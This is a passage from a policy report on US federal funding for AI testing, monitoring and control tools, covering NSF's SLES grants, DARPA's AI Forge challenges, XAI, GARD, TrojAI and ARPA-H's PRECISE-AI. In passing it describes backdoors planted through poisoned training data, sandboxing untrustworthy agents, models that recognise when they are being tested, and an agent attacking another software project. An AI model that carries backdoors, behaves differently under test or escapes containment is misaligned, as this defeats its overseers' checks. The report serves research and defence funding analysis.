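| Guarantees | 5 | Harvard; Pennsylvania; Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta; UCLA and Illinois |
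| Testing | 2 | Virginia; Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Monitoring | 2 | Wisconsin–Madison; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
| Guardrails | 2 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina |

Several projects serve more than one tool, so someone else might classify one or two of them differently, but the pattern would be the same. Only two of the 11 (Harvard's, and the one at UCLA and Illinois) are clearly about generative AI, and most of the others concern cars, robots or power grids. The call also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of models, but none of the 11 summaries mentions it.

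The applicants' backgrounds probably explain this. Most SLES investigators come from control theory, formal methods or the engineering of physical systems, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett, Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2025). Researchers in these fields have long experience of proving that a machine will stay within limits, and they proposed more work of that kind.

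### Three of the projects

The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina are developing a guardrail for autonomous machines. A learned controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, normally steers the machine. If the machine risks leaving a region known to be safe, a more conservative controller that engineers can verify takes over. Illinois's mechanical engineering department mentions self-driving cars and aeroplanes as uses.

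A benefits agent that passes difficult claims to a caseworker follows the same principle. But the method is hard to transfer to office work, because an aeroplane's distance from its planned path is easy to calculate, while no one can write an equation for when an agent has misread a medical letter.

The University of Virginia's CRASH project tests self-driving software. It generates rare but realistic traffic scenarios, looks for ones in which the software fails, and improves the software so that the same failure doesn't recur. This could find dangerous failures with far fewer tests than random driving would need, but only in scenarios that the generator can produce.

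The second-round project at Illinois, led by Han Zhao and Tong Zhang, is much closer to what the benefits office needs. It aims to measure whether language models respond properly to unusual cases, give consistent answers in similar contexts, and serve the user's purpose without misleading. Such measurements usually require people to label a model's answers, which is slow, and different people label differently. Zhao and Zhang want to compute the measures automatically using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics.

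Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the benefits agent sees the same claim in two wordings. With the first it approves the claim 80 per cent of the time and refuses it 20 per cent of the time. With the second it approves 60 per cent of the time, refuses 20 per cent and passes the claim to a caseworker 20 per cent. If changing an approval into a refusal costs 1 and changing it into a referral costs 0.5, the distance between the two distributions is

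0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If the missing approvals had become refusals, the distance would be 0.2. The measure thus counts a serious inconsistency more heavily than a mild one, and using it doesn't require knowing the right decision. But it can't detect that an agent is applying an outdated rule to every claim, because that agent is consistent.

### What the programme had achieved by 2025

These descriptions date from near the start of the grants, so they are mostly plans. NSF's test of success for the programme as a whole was whether developers could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable conditions, and back that explanation with rigorous evidence.

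In February 2025 SLES investigators met other safety researchers in Philadelphia, and their report shows that the field was still far from passing that test. Alur and colleagues write that today's complex models come with "no safety guarantees regarding their predictions". They list a serious limitation of each main approach:

- testing gives no formal guarantee and may not resemble real use;
- formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, struggles with large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning;
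- statistical verification copes better with uncertain models but gives only probabilistic guarantees;
- monitoring lacks correct answers to compare with while the system is running.

The benefits office also faces the last of these. The first grants were little more than a year old at the time, and the second round had barely started. The report is therefore weak evidence about what SLES will eventually produce, but better evidence that $20 million wasn't going to settle these questions.

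The participants asked for more research, including shared benchmarks and competitions that cover many kinds of safety problems. Like Kraprayoon, they argued that companies neglect this work because it earns them little, though many participants depend on public funding themselves.

### Institutes and shared infrastructure

NSF also supports AI institutes, large centres that usually involve several universities. In September 2024, one of them, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), awarded five seed grants totalling $685,000, according to UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024). Only part of the money went to measuring or constraining AI. One grant was for safety and trust in autonomous vehicles, and another was for frameworks for language models in academia. The other three concerned health information, educational disparities and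 AI-generated social media during disasters.

Institutes whose names don't suggest it also produce relevant work. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of how safely models behave in six scientific fields, acknowledges an institute for AI in cyber defence. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) acknowledges TILOS, an institute that mainly studies optimisation. A search of programme titles would miss both. *SoSBench* also acknowledges the Navy, the Air Force, DARPA, NASA, the Department of Homeland Security and three private funders, so NSF deserves only part of the credit for it.

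Ordinary grants are easier to classify. Three recent examples appear in copies of award records on OpenGrants and in AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models* and *Enabling a Safe and Directive Multi-modal Foundation Model Ecosystem*.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Measuring or constraining AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | $600,000 | Software that includes monitoring for hidden instructions in prompts | Yes |
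| Cornell | $594,753 | Ways to control what generative models produce | Yes |
| UC Davis | $599,721 | AI models for food science, with red teaming and guardrails | Partly |

The Cornell and Davis grants began in September 2025, and the Case Western grant appears to have begun in 2026, judging by its award number. NSF therefore continued to fund such work after SLES closed and after the change of administration. Case Western's software also deals with hidden instructions, which are a form of attack, and SLES excluded work on attacks.

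NSF has also funded shared infrastructure for evaluating the safety of language models. An award record on GrantEngine describes a library of data, a collection of models, a store of attacks and defences, a hub of evaluators, and a public challenge to test them all. A team with a new guardrail could compare it with others under the same attacks, which would help address the lack of comparable measures. As with any public test, developers could train their guardrails to stop those specific attacks.

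Researchers have also received support other than grants. In 2024, NSF and the Energy Department chose projects for a national research pilot whose goals included testing and validating AI systems and making models easier to interpret. One of the projects uses brain-inspired algorithms to make large language models more transparent, according to Drexel Magazine.

### Cancelled grants and changed priorities

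In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that it judged out of line with its priorities, including grants for work on diversity and misinformation. Within weeks it had cancelled more than a thousand. That total doesn't show how much research on tools for measuring and constraining AI was lost. Many of the cancelled projects had nothing to do with AI, though some of the misinformation projects may have developed ways to check what AI systems produce.

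An executive order of August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review discretionary awards and favours institutions with lower overheads, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The review makes agencies more answerable to elected leaders but weakens the principle that researchers judge which proposals are best. Appointees could reject a proposal to study whether AI treats some benefit claimants unfairly, even if researchers rated it highly.

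On 25 April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy and approves its largest awards. By early July he had not replaced any of them.

NSF says it is changing direction because science has changed and industry and philanthropy now play a larger part. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), the official performing the director's duties promised a portfolio with the highest return on investment, fewer and simpler funding calls, and the use of AI to speed up discovery. Simpler calls would save applicants time, but reducing the number of calls may make narrow ones like SLES, which attracted researchers to a neglected subject, rarer.

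Using AI for discovery is also different from finding out whether AI works. In August 2026 NSF announced regional hubs to give more scientists access to computing power for AI. In October it announced an Office of Metascience, which will measure NSF's own methods rather than AI systems, by running experiments on how researchers respond to new ways of reviewing and funding science.

### NSF's AI budget

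NSF puts its investment in AI at over $700 million a year, which covers basic AI research, the use of AI in other sciences and studies of its economic and social effects. The $10 million a year that NSF advertised for SLES was about 1.4 per cent of that, and the federal part alone was probably nearer 1 per cent. Both percentages understate NSF's funding for these tools because they leave out the institutes and ordinary grants.

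| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | 9,060.0 | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 |
| Research and education | 8,348.5 | 8,114.8 | 3,409.5 |
| AI | over 700 a year | over 700 a year | 655.2 |

The President's request for 2027 would cut NSF's budget by 55 per cent but its AI funding by perhaps 6 to 10 per cent, so AI's share of the budget would roughly double, from about 8 to 17 per cent. The request is 79 per cent below the $18.9 billion that Congress had authorised for that year, which is possible because an authorisation doesn't guarantee funding. NSF gets its money from the same bill as NIST, so it too has only temporary funding for 2027.

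NSF estimates that under the request it would fund 7 per cent of competitive proposals, down from 18 per cent. In 2021, NSF's director told Congress that the agency could already fund only half of the proposals that deserved it. The 7 per cent estimate is for NSF as a whole, and the rate for AI proposals might fall less because the AI budget would be cut less. Researchers who want to build measuring tools would still lose support from other fields they rely on, such as statistics and the social sciences.

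### X-Labs

NSF's largest new initiative is X-Labs, which it launched in May 2026 with a planned $1.5 billion over a decade. An X-Lab is an independent team of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs that receives money as it reaches agreed milestones. In August, NSF separately announced over $1.5 billion for 12 calls in foundational research. Neither sum is set aside for AI safety.

NSF named two X-Labs topics in May, and NSF added three in September:

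- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging;
- components for connecting quantum systems;
- AI for physical systems, which NSF now calls "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems";
- "From Sequence to Function";
- "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

None of the five is about measuring or constraining AI. The first includes AI that helps produce images, which is an application. A team working on AI for physical systems would need to test whether its machines were safe, as many SLES projects do, but the tests would be a by-product. AI Forge, which NSF runs with DARPA, is a much more direct attempt to develop the missing tools.

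The X-Labs model might nevertheless suit some of the tools that ordinary NSF grants neglect. A three-year grant rewards a team for publishing a method, and nobody may be left to maintain the software afterwards. NSF could instead set milestones that require a drift detector to work on real benefit claims, first on past rule changes and then in several offices. The September topics completed the 2026 list, so NSF could add such a topic in 2027 at the earliest.

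## Funding through defence, energy and health agencies

DARPA's AI Forge is the federal programme aimed most directly at the missing tools. It offers university teams funding for research on interpretability, control and robustness against attackers. The AI Action Plan directs DARPA to lead this research with CAISI and NSF. The Energy Department does some AI testing but mainly funds the use of AI in science. In health, one research programme addresses a problem almost identical to that of the benefits agent that keeps using an outdated rule.

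### AI Forge's 15 challenges

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on a list of problems that matter to national security but bring companies no quick return. DARPA published the list on 1 June as 15 challenges in three groups, and plans to revisit the list every six months.

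| Group | Challenge | What the research should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal interpretability | Predictions and explanations of failures, based on the mechanisms inside a model |
| | Long failures | The cause of a failure that took many steps, found without access to the model's internals |
| | Automated explanation | Explanations suited to each kind of user, with checks that they are true |
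| | Agents | A trace of an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory |
| | AI for science | Ways to check results that exceed human expertise |
| Control | Steerability | Models that signal when they are unsure and hand over to a person |
| | Provenance | A record of where each component came from and what has changed |
| | Sandboxing | Containment, with strong evidence that it holds |
| | Runtime control | Corrections fast enough to take effect while an agent is working |
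| | Predictive evaluation | Tests whose results predict performance in use |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | Models that withstand harmful data nobody can find |
| | Adaptive adversaries | Defences that adjust during an attack |
| | Groups of agents | Groups that keep working safely after an attacker takes over some members |
| | Continual learning | Safe ways to learn from live data |
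| | Benchmarks | Common measures that officials can rely on when they approve a system |

The list shows little sign that the companies at the workshop steered public money towards problems they wanted solved for free and away from tests that could embarrass them, though they had an obvious interest in doing so. It includes red teaming for deception and methods for tracing a failure without the developer's help.

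Some of the challenges make pessimistic assumptions. DARPA, for instance, thinks that nobody can guarantee an internet-scale training set is clean, and that a small, fixed number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor. It therefore wants training methods that limit how much any suspect data can influence the model, and tests that detect a backdoor's effects when nobody has found the files that caused it.

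For the sandboxing challenge, DARPA likewise assumes that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. It wants strict limits on the agent's actions and on where information can flow, so that an agent working with both secret and public files can't mix them. But checking every action before it takes effect may be too slow. If the benefits agent takes 50 steps on each claim and each check takes two seconds, checking every step would add 100 seconds per claim, compared with four seconds for checking only the decision and the letter to the claimant. Reviewers could look at the other 48 steps, or a random sample of them, afterwards. Delaying those checks is safe only if the operator has correctly judged which steps are dangerous.

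A fair test of steerability would have to count needless referrals as well as mistakes. Otherwise, a model could pass by referring every claim to a caseworker.

### The second cycle

DARPA has since reorganised the list into nine questions. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists them in four groups on its website, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The last column of the table below gives the closest match among the original challenges.

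| Group | Question for the second cycle | Closest original challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Causal interpretability |
| | Establish causal accountability | Long failures; agents |
| Control | Enforce authorised bounds | Sandboxing; runtime control |
| | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Steerability |
| | Control autonomous research and experiments | None; sandboxing touched on it |
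| Robustness | Preserve a mission's integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adaptive adversaries |
| | Keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption | Compromised training data |
| Assurance | Verify scientific results that exceed human expertise | AI for science |
| | Maintain defensible assurance over time | Predictive evaluation |

The assurance group is new, although both of its questions grew out of older challenges. The second is now how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The original challenge focused on evidence gathered before deployment, so the new wording is closer to what an office needs when its rules or its supplier's model change. The question about autonomous research is a more substantial addition, and it is timely because AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it.

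Provenance, automated explanation, continual learning, groups of agents and robustness benchmarks no longer have their own headings. They may still fit under the broader questions, but a team wanting to build a provenance tool would have to present it as something else.

Revising the list often keeps it current in a field that changes monthly, but it also makes follow-up work harder, because DARPA may change the list twice before a year-long project ends.

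### Who can apply, and for how much

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the notice that asked universities in June to describe their skills, gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for AI Forge awards. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, each lasting up to 12 months. But the first competition capped a project's total budget at $1.5 million, including overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The cap excludes computing costs, for which the programme offers cloud services and model credits.

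The cap is a better basis than the advertised range for estimating the cost of the first cycle. Ten awards would come to at most $15 million plus computing, compared with $30 million at the top of the range. If a university charges overheads of 50 per cent on its direct costs, a $1.5 million award leaves $1 million for research.

Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. The people leading it must be US citizens or permanent residents, and the principal investigator must spend at least a fifth of their time on it. Other foreign researchers can take part after government approval. Companies can join as partners, but the Energy Department's national laboratories can't take part, which excludes some of the government's most experienced evaluators.

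Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition and a Governing Council chooses the winners:

1. A university submits one five-page abstract on one challenge.
2. The council invites the best teams to a Pitch Day, in person or online.
3. It selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

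The limit of one abstract per university keeps large universities from flooding the competition, but it also leaves the first selection to university administrators. A university with two excellent teams has to hold one back for a later cycle. The forum had 129 member institutions in late August. If all of them applied and ten won, about 8 per cent would succeed.

A team can build a prototype or compare existing methods in a year, but it cannot find out in that time whether a test result predicts how a system behaves over its first year of use, which is one of the things DARPA most wants to know. The programme would need to fund some teams twice, or pay someone else to collect that evidence later.

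DARPA tells AI companies that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". The university teams gain access to large models and computing power they could rarely afford. The companies would influence checks on their own products, but DARPA expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which should make the tests easier for outsiders to repeat.

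By late August DARPA had closed AI Forge's first cycle. GovSignals listed no active projects or published results at that point, and DARPA's own programme page lists no awards. On 20 November Targeted News Service carried an announcement that New Mexico State University leads one of ten teams with DARPA grants to build AI that people can trust with life-or-death decisions. That university isn't on AI Forge's membership list, so the grant probably belongs to a different programme. AI Forge offers money for work on a well-designed list of questions, but nobody can yet judge it by its tools.

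### The programmes that led to AI Forge

DARPA has worked on explaining AI for a decade. Its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded research to build models that could explain their outputs without losing much accuracy, and to find out whether the explanations helped people decide when to trust the models. DARPA funded many university and company teams. In 2017, for example, it gave Texas A&M $1.6 million to study how to explain algorithms' recommendations, according to Campus Technology's *Texas A&M Lands $1.6 Million to Study Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017).

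The most usable result of XAI still available is the Explainable AI Toolkit, a free collection of software. One of its packages covers up small parts of an image, runs the model again each time and records how much the answer changes. It then draws a map of the areas that affected the answer most. Like editing a prompt, this tests for causes without access to the model's internals. But if a model labels a lorry as a tank, a map that highlights the wheels doesn't explain why the model made that mistake.

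The next large programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and dealt with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. For instance, a printed sticker on a road sign can make an image classifier misread the sign. Researchers kept publishing defences that others soon broke, because the inventors had tested them only against weak attacks. GARD therefore funded both new defences and shared tools for attacking and testing models. It produced Armory, a testbed for running many attacks under the same conditions, and supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that companies and universities also use.

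The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors, a type of hidden fault, in finished models. To test detection methods, NIST trained large numbers of models, planted backdoors in some of them and kept secret which ones. Research teams submitted software that examined each model and estimated the probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST has published many of these models, so anyone can test a new detector on them.

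| Programme | Main problem | What outsiders can use today |
|---|---|---|
| XAI (DARPA) | People can't tell why a model gave an answer | Free explanation software, strongest for images |
| GARD (DARPA) | Altered inputs fool a model | Attack library and testbed |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | A secret trigger sets off hidden behaviour | Models with known backdoors, for testing detectors |

All three programmes produced tools that other people can run, which many research grants do not. The testing tools have probably stayed useful longer than the defences, because a defence becomes obsolete when someone breaks it, while researchers can add the new attack to a testbed. But the programmes began before chatbots and agents were common, and much of their work concerned models that classify images. A planted backdoor is also easier to define than the misconduct of an agent whose reasoning leads it to attack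 a stranger's software project.

More recent work is closer to current systems. DARPA's AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical guarantees of what a model can do, and its SABER programme is building a red team to attack military AI under realistic conditions. IARPA's BENGAL programme studies the weaknesses of large language models. DARPA has also given the University of Maryland and New York University $1.8 million to develop benchmarks for language models' robustness and accuracy, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

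Award amounts like these are easier to interpret than DARPA's total spending on AI. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that about 70 per cent of the agency's programmes used AI in some form (ASDNews, *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*, 2024). That figure would include a programme that used AI to steer a drone, even if the programme did nothing to help test the drone's software.

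### The Pentagon's own testing tools

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office set up and funded the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of free software libraries for the staff who test the department's systems. The libraries share a common interface, so a tester can use separate libraries to search a dataset for faulty labels, add blur or haze to the images, and attack the model without rewriting the code for each. Some of the libraries adapt research software for testers, building on XAI's explanation software and the attack library that GARD supported.

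These libraries mostly suit models that recognise objects in pictures, so they would do little for a benefits agent. The same office has tried a method that would be easier to adapt. In a pilot on military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in language models that summarise medical notes or answer patients' questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, though that number, like other red-team findings, isn't a failure rate. The pilot shows that people can red team an AI system for their own job without being computer scientists. Experienced caseworkers could do the same for the benefits agent.

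The Pentagon also supports research on building tests into a system's design. *Trusted AI Systems Engineering Challenge* describes a competition run by the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university network that works for the Defense Department. Several teams proposed ways to assess trustworthiness, including statistical methods for estimating how well an AI system will perform in conditions new to it. These were demonstrations, and a testing office would still have to try them on real systems.

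It has become harder to find out who is responsible for the Pentagon's tools. The Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that its redesigned website names only two officials and that spokespeople declined to describe other senior positions. The office has promised that its existing programmes will continue "uninterrupted", and the new name is no reason to doubt this for the test libraries. But free software needs maintenance, and outside users can't easily judge whether to depend on a tool if they don't know who maintains it.

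### The Energy Department

The Energy Department is well suited to testing AI because it has classified knowledge and supercomputers. Its nuclear security agency has already helped Anthropic build the nuclear classifier. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of how much a model helps people with physical laboratory work. A software company can't measure this uplift well alone.

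Some of the department's grants concern AI in the power grid. The University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes a project to protect models that detect faults and make split-second decisions about the electricity supply. Nobody can review these decisions before they take effect, so the protection has to work automatically, as in DARPA's challenge on runtime control.

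The department's best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, has a different purpose. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to build a platform for scientific discovery that combines AI with supercomputers, quantum systems and laboratory instruments. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Northwestern Now's *Northwestern projects receive Genesis Mission funding* (2026). The department added 18 projects on 8 October, bringing the first year's total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Penn State, which leads three of the projects, links the first phase to a $293 million funding call.

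Very little of this money should count as funding for tools that measure or constrain AI. One typical project, led by the University of Southern California, will develop a new kind of AI to predict turbulence for uses in energy, transport and manufacturing (Brooks (2026), in *Genesis Mission*). Any tests the team runs will provide evidence about that one model. A useful criterion for classifying such a grant is whether its product would help someone with no interest in the scientific result. A method for detecting when any scientific model is operating outside the range of its training data would meet this criterion, but a more accurate turbulence model would not.

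The Genesis Mission creates a strong demand for better tests. If its models start producing results that no human expert can readily check, the department will need the methods that AI Forge seeks in its first assurance question. Physics and chemistry are good places to develop them, because experiments can often show whether a model was right. Setting aside even 2 per cent of $293 million for independent checks of the projects' models would provide almost $6 million, enough for about four AI Forge projects at the first cycle's cap.

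### PRECISE-AI and clinical monitoring

Hospitals already use AI to read scans and warn of serious illness, and these tools can get worse after approval. A hospital may buy a new scanner, for example, or start treating an older population. PRECISE-AI, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), funds research on detecting and correcting this decline. Congress created ARPA-H in 2022 on the model of DARPA. The programme's method has four parts:

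1. Extract correct answers automatically from later medical records, such as a biopsy result.
2. Compare them with the tool's outputs to detect a fall in performance.
3. Find the cause and correct the tool.
4. Tell clinicians how uncertain the tool's output is, in a form they can act on.

The first part is the most valuable and probably the hardest. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show cancer. It flags 300 scans, including 80 of the 100 that show cancer. Doctors follow up the flagged patients, so the records soon show which flags were right. The 20 patients whose cancer the tool missed look healthy until they develop symptoms.

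After the hospital changes its scanner, the tool flags 280 scans a year and catches only 60 cancers, so the number of missed cancers doubles to 40. But the early evidence comes only from the flagged scans, where the share of correct flags falls from 27 to 21 per cent. In a typical month, correct flags drop from about seven to five, which could easily be chance.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged scans would remove this blind spot, but it is much less efficient than in the benefits office. The benefits agent gets one claim in 20 wrong when it is working normally, whereas only about one unflagged scan in 243 contains a missed cancer, even after the decline. A radiologist would have to reread hundreds of scans to find one error, on average. This is why ARPA-H wants methods that estimate performance from indirect evidence.

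Automatically correcting a tool also creates a new version that somebody has to test. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their original application. If the agency accepts the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without applying again. The plan can state which corrections are allowed and which tests the new version must pass.

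The benefits office could use part of this research. Any office would benefit from methods that distinguish a change in the incoming cases from a change in the tool, and from better ways of showing uncertainty to staff. Methods for extracting correct answers from records would transfer less well. Appeals, like biopsies, cover only a selected group, because people who receive money by mistake seldom appeal. And no later event shows the right decision on a claim as clearly as a biopsy shows cancer. If PRECISE-AI's teams reported how their detectors performed when correct answers were scarce or came from a selected group of cases, other public offices could judge whether the methods suited them.

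### Do defence tools reach civilian users?

In NSF's launch announcement for AI Forge, assistant director Erwin Gianchandani predicted that the programme would help national security "and, ultimately, all Americans". The programme's design gives some reason to expect civilian benefits. Universities do the work, the results should come with open-source licences, and the same companies supply models to military and civilian users. If a team finds a better way to keep an agent within its permissions, a developer could build it into a product that the benefits office later buys.

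History supports part of the claim. Anyone can download the software from XAI and GARD or test a detector on TrojAI's models. Some DARPA research also starts from civilian problems. The 2017 Texas A&M project cited recommendations about patients' diagnosis and treatment, and the University of Maryland presents its benchmarks as relevant to customer service chatbots as well as to high-stakes decisions. Defence agencies also have the advantage of taking deliberate attacks seriously from the start, and a tool that withstands attacks from a hostile government should be able to handle a fraudster's letter.

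The main reason for doubt is that civilian offices had little say in choosing the problems. AI Forge's website lists 13 government sponsors, and all except NSF and CAISI belong to the defence and intelligence world. In its challenge on continual learning, for example, DARPA takes the position that the advantages of learning from live data outweigh the risks. That may be true on a battlefield where an enemy changes tactics within hours. A benefits office would usually be wiser to keep its AI agent unchanged until someone has tested the next version, because two people with the same claim should get the same decision. None of the 15 challenges is about fairness between groups or helping people appeal decisions.

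To use free software, an office also needs staff who can install it, examples that resemble its own work and support when it fails. The Pentagon pays a separate office to provide this help to its own testers, but no civilian agency has a support programme on that scale. GSA could take on this role through its platform for trying out AI systems, with CAISI's help, since both already plan to give agencies evaluation tools.

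The evidence therefore shows that civilians can obtain code produced by defence research, but not that public offices outside defence often use it. Download counts wouldn't show this either, because most downloads probably come from researchers and companies. DARPA could find out at little expense by inviting a civilian agency to join the Governing Council and asking some teams to demonstrate their tools on a second task, such as an agent that takes over half-processed benefit claims. A runtime control that stops harmful actions in a military exercise but delays one in ten honest claims would need more work before a civilian office adopted it, and the team would learn this while it still had money to fix the problem.

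## Comparing the spending with the gaps

Most of the federal money that can be matched to a particular tool goes to measuring what models can do. Much less goes to monitoring models, explaining them or having outsiders check them.

### Gaps and money, tool by tool

Agencies rarely publish how much of a programme's funding goes to one tool, so the amounts below are minimums. A dash marks a tool or programme with no separate published figure.

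| Tool | Grade of the main gap | Federal programmes | Money enacted or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a model can do | Unproven as a guide to real work | CAISI; NIST's other AI work; Carnegie Mellon centre; DARPA benchmark award | 2026: up to $10 million for CAISI and about $45 million for the rest of NIST's AI work. Awards: $7.8 million |
| Testing whether results hold in use | Missing for models that recognise a test, otherwise unproven | CAISI; SLES; AI Forge | Awards: $2.8 million |
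| Monitoring after release | Missing for small, widespread harms; unproven where correct answers are scarce | SLES; PRECISE-AI | Awards: $2.0 million from SLES. PRECISE-AI: – |
| Limiting what a system can do | Unproven, with no agreed test of guardrails | SLES; ordinary NSF grants; AI Forge | Awards: $8.5 million |
| Explaining behaviour | Unproven on natural faults, missing for early warning | AI Forge; NSF's shared infrastructure for studying models | – |
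| Independent checking | Out of reach | CAISI's agreements with developers, GSA and OpenMined | – |

CAISI's money is counted in only one row, although the centre also tests safeguards and checks developers' claims. Adding up the column would be misleading because NIST's figures are for one year and most awards cover several. The SLES figures assume that each first-round project received the average grant of about $1 million. The limiting row includes five SLES projects on mathematical guarantees; without them, its total would be about $3.6 million.

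Independent checking has the least federal support, because no federal programme pays outside auditors to examine AI systems. Monitoring has only slightly more, and neither of its two SLES projects is clearly about generative AI. Of the money for testing, only $800,000 went to a project on language models, and none of the listed awards is specifically for finding out how to test a model that recognises when it is being tested. Funding for explaining how models work depends heavily on AI Forge, which had published no awards by late August, though some ordinary NSF grants also support interpretability.

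Research on limiting AI systems has the most award money, but mostly for machines such as cars and robots. None of it pays for a shared test of guardrails. Even the funding for measuring AI systems may include little for the important task of checking whether benchmark scores predict performance at work, since NIST doesn't show how much it spends on this.

### The share of federal AI research

The official total comes from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. NITRD counts core AI research, which is mainly about AI, separately from the AI parts of other research, such as robotics or the analysis of medical data.

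| $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI research | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI parts of other research | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| **Total** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |
| NIST's part of the total | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| NIST's share | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

NIST's share rises in the last column only because the 2026 figures are the President's request, which proposed large cuts elsewhere. Congress did not make all of those cuts, and it kept NSF's budget close to its 2025 level. NITRD still used the requested amounts when it published these figures in May 2026, a year after the request.

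Some sources also give a lower total for 2025, about $3.3 billion. It may come from an older NITRD supplement, which lists the amounts requested for that year. NIST's $55 million for 2026 would be 1.7 per cent of that total, compared with 1.3 per cent of the newer total of $4.19 billion. CAISI's $10 million would be 0.3 per cent of the lower total and 0.24 per cent of the newer one.

These percentages are rough because they divide 2026 money by a 2025 total, and because agencies draw the boundary of AI research differently. NIST's 2025 figure for AI is $51.0 million in its own budget papers but $55.5 million in NITRD's figures. The percentages also depend on which total is used. The National Institutes of Health account for 30 per cent of the $4.19 billion, and more than three-quarters of their share is AI within other research. If only core AI research is counted, NIST's share is 2.0 per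 cent.

The defence figures are incomplete. NITRD's tables include $323.9 million for core AI research at DARPA in 2025 but none of the AI work within the agency's other research, although most of its programmes used AI by 2024. The tables have no line for NSA or for IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

The largest uncertainty is how much of other agencies' grant money funds work on these tools. One per cent of AI research spending outside NIST is $41 million, four times CAISI's budget. Two programmes give a rough idea of the percentage. SLES's advertised funding was about 1.4 per cent of NSF's yearly AI spending, and ten AI Forge awards at the maximum size would be less than 5 per cent of DARPA's spending on core AI research. If 1 to 5 per cent of AI research spending outside NIST goes to these tools, and all of NIST's does, the total share is 2.3 to 6.3 per cent.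 The lower end seems more likely, because the health institutes and the Energy Department mainly use AI to study other subjects.

The government could replace this guess with a real figure at little cost. NITRD already divides AI research into six areas, one of which includes interpretability and control, while another covers standards, benchmarks and evaluation. Agencies would only need to report their spending on each. Until they do, someone could estimate the share by drawing 400 AI awards at random, with larger awards more likely to be drawn, and having two people classify each one. If the true share were 5 per cent, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of it.

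### Britain, foundations and companies

The UK's AISI has £66 million a year, according to its own website. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that is about $89 million, nearly nine times CAISI's budget and more than NIST's entire AI line. The gap is about to widen, because in October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give a period, so the £120 million shouldn't be treated as yearly funding. Spread over three years, for instance, it would raise AISI's budget to £106 million a year.

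AISI also receives outside money for its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the project's funding at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution is worth about $7.5 million, three-quarters of what CAISI receives in a year.

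Foundations matter a great deal in a field with so little public money. Open Philanthropy's $25 million for agent benchmarks and the $40 million it planned for safety research total about three times the federal awards in the table above. This comparison somewhat overstates the foundation's relative spending, because the table misses many federal grants and the $40 million was only planned. Still, a federal funder who ignored this money could easily fund work that already had a sponsor.

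Company spending is the hardest to compare because developers publish no totals for these tools, and nobody outside the companies knows what they spend on filters, red teams or searches of their own records. Their gifts to public bodies are a poor guide to this spending. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, but the lab will use AI to detect biological threats rather than develop tools to measure or constrain AI. The credits may also cost the companies much less than their face value.

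### What besides money holds the tools back

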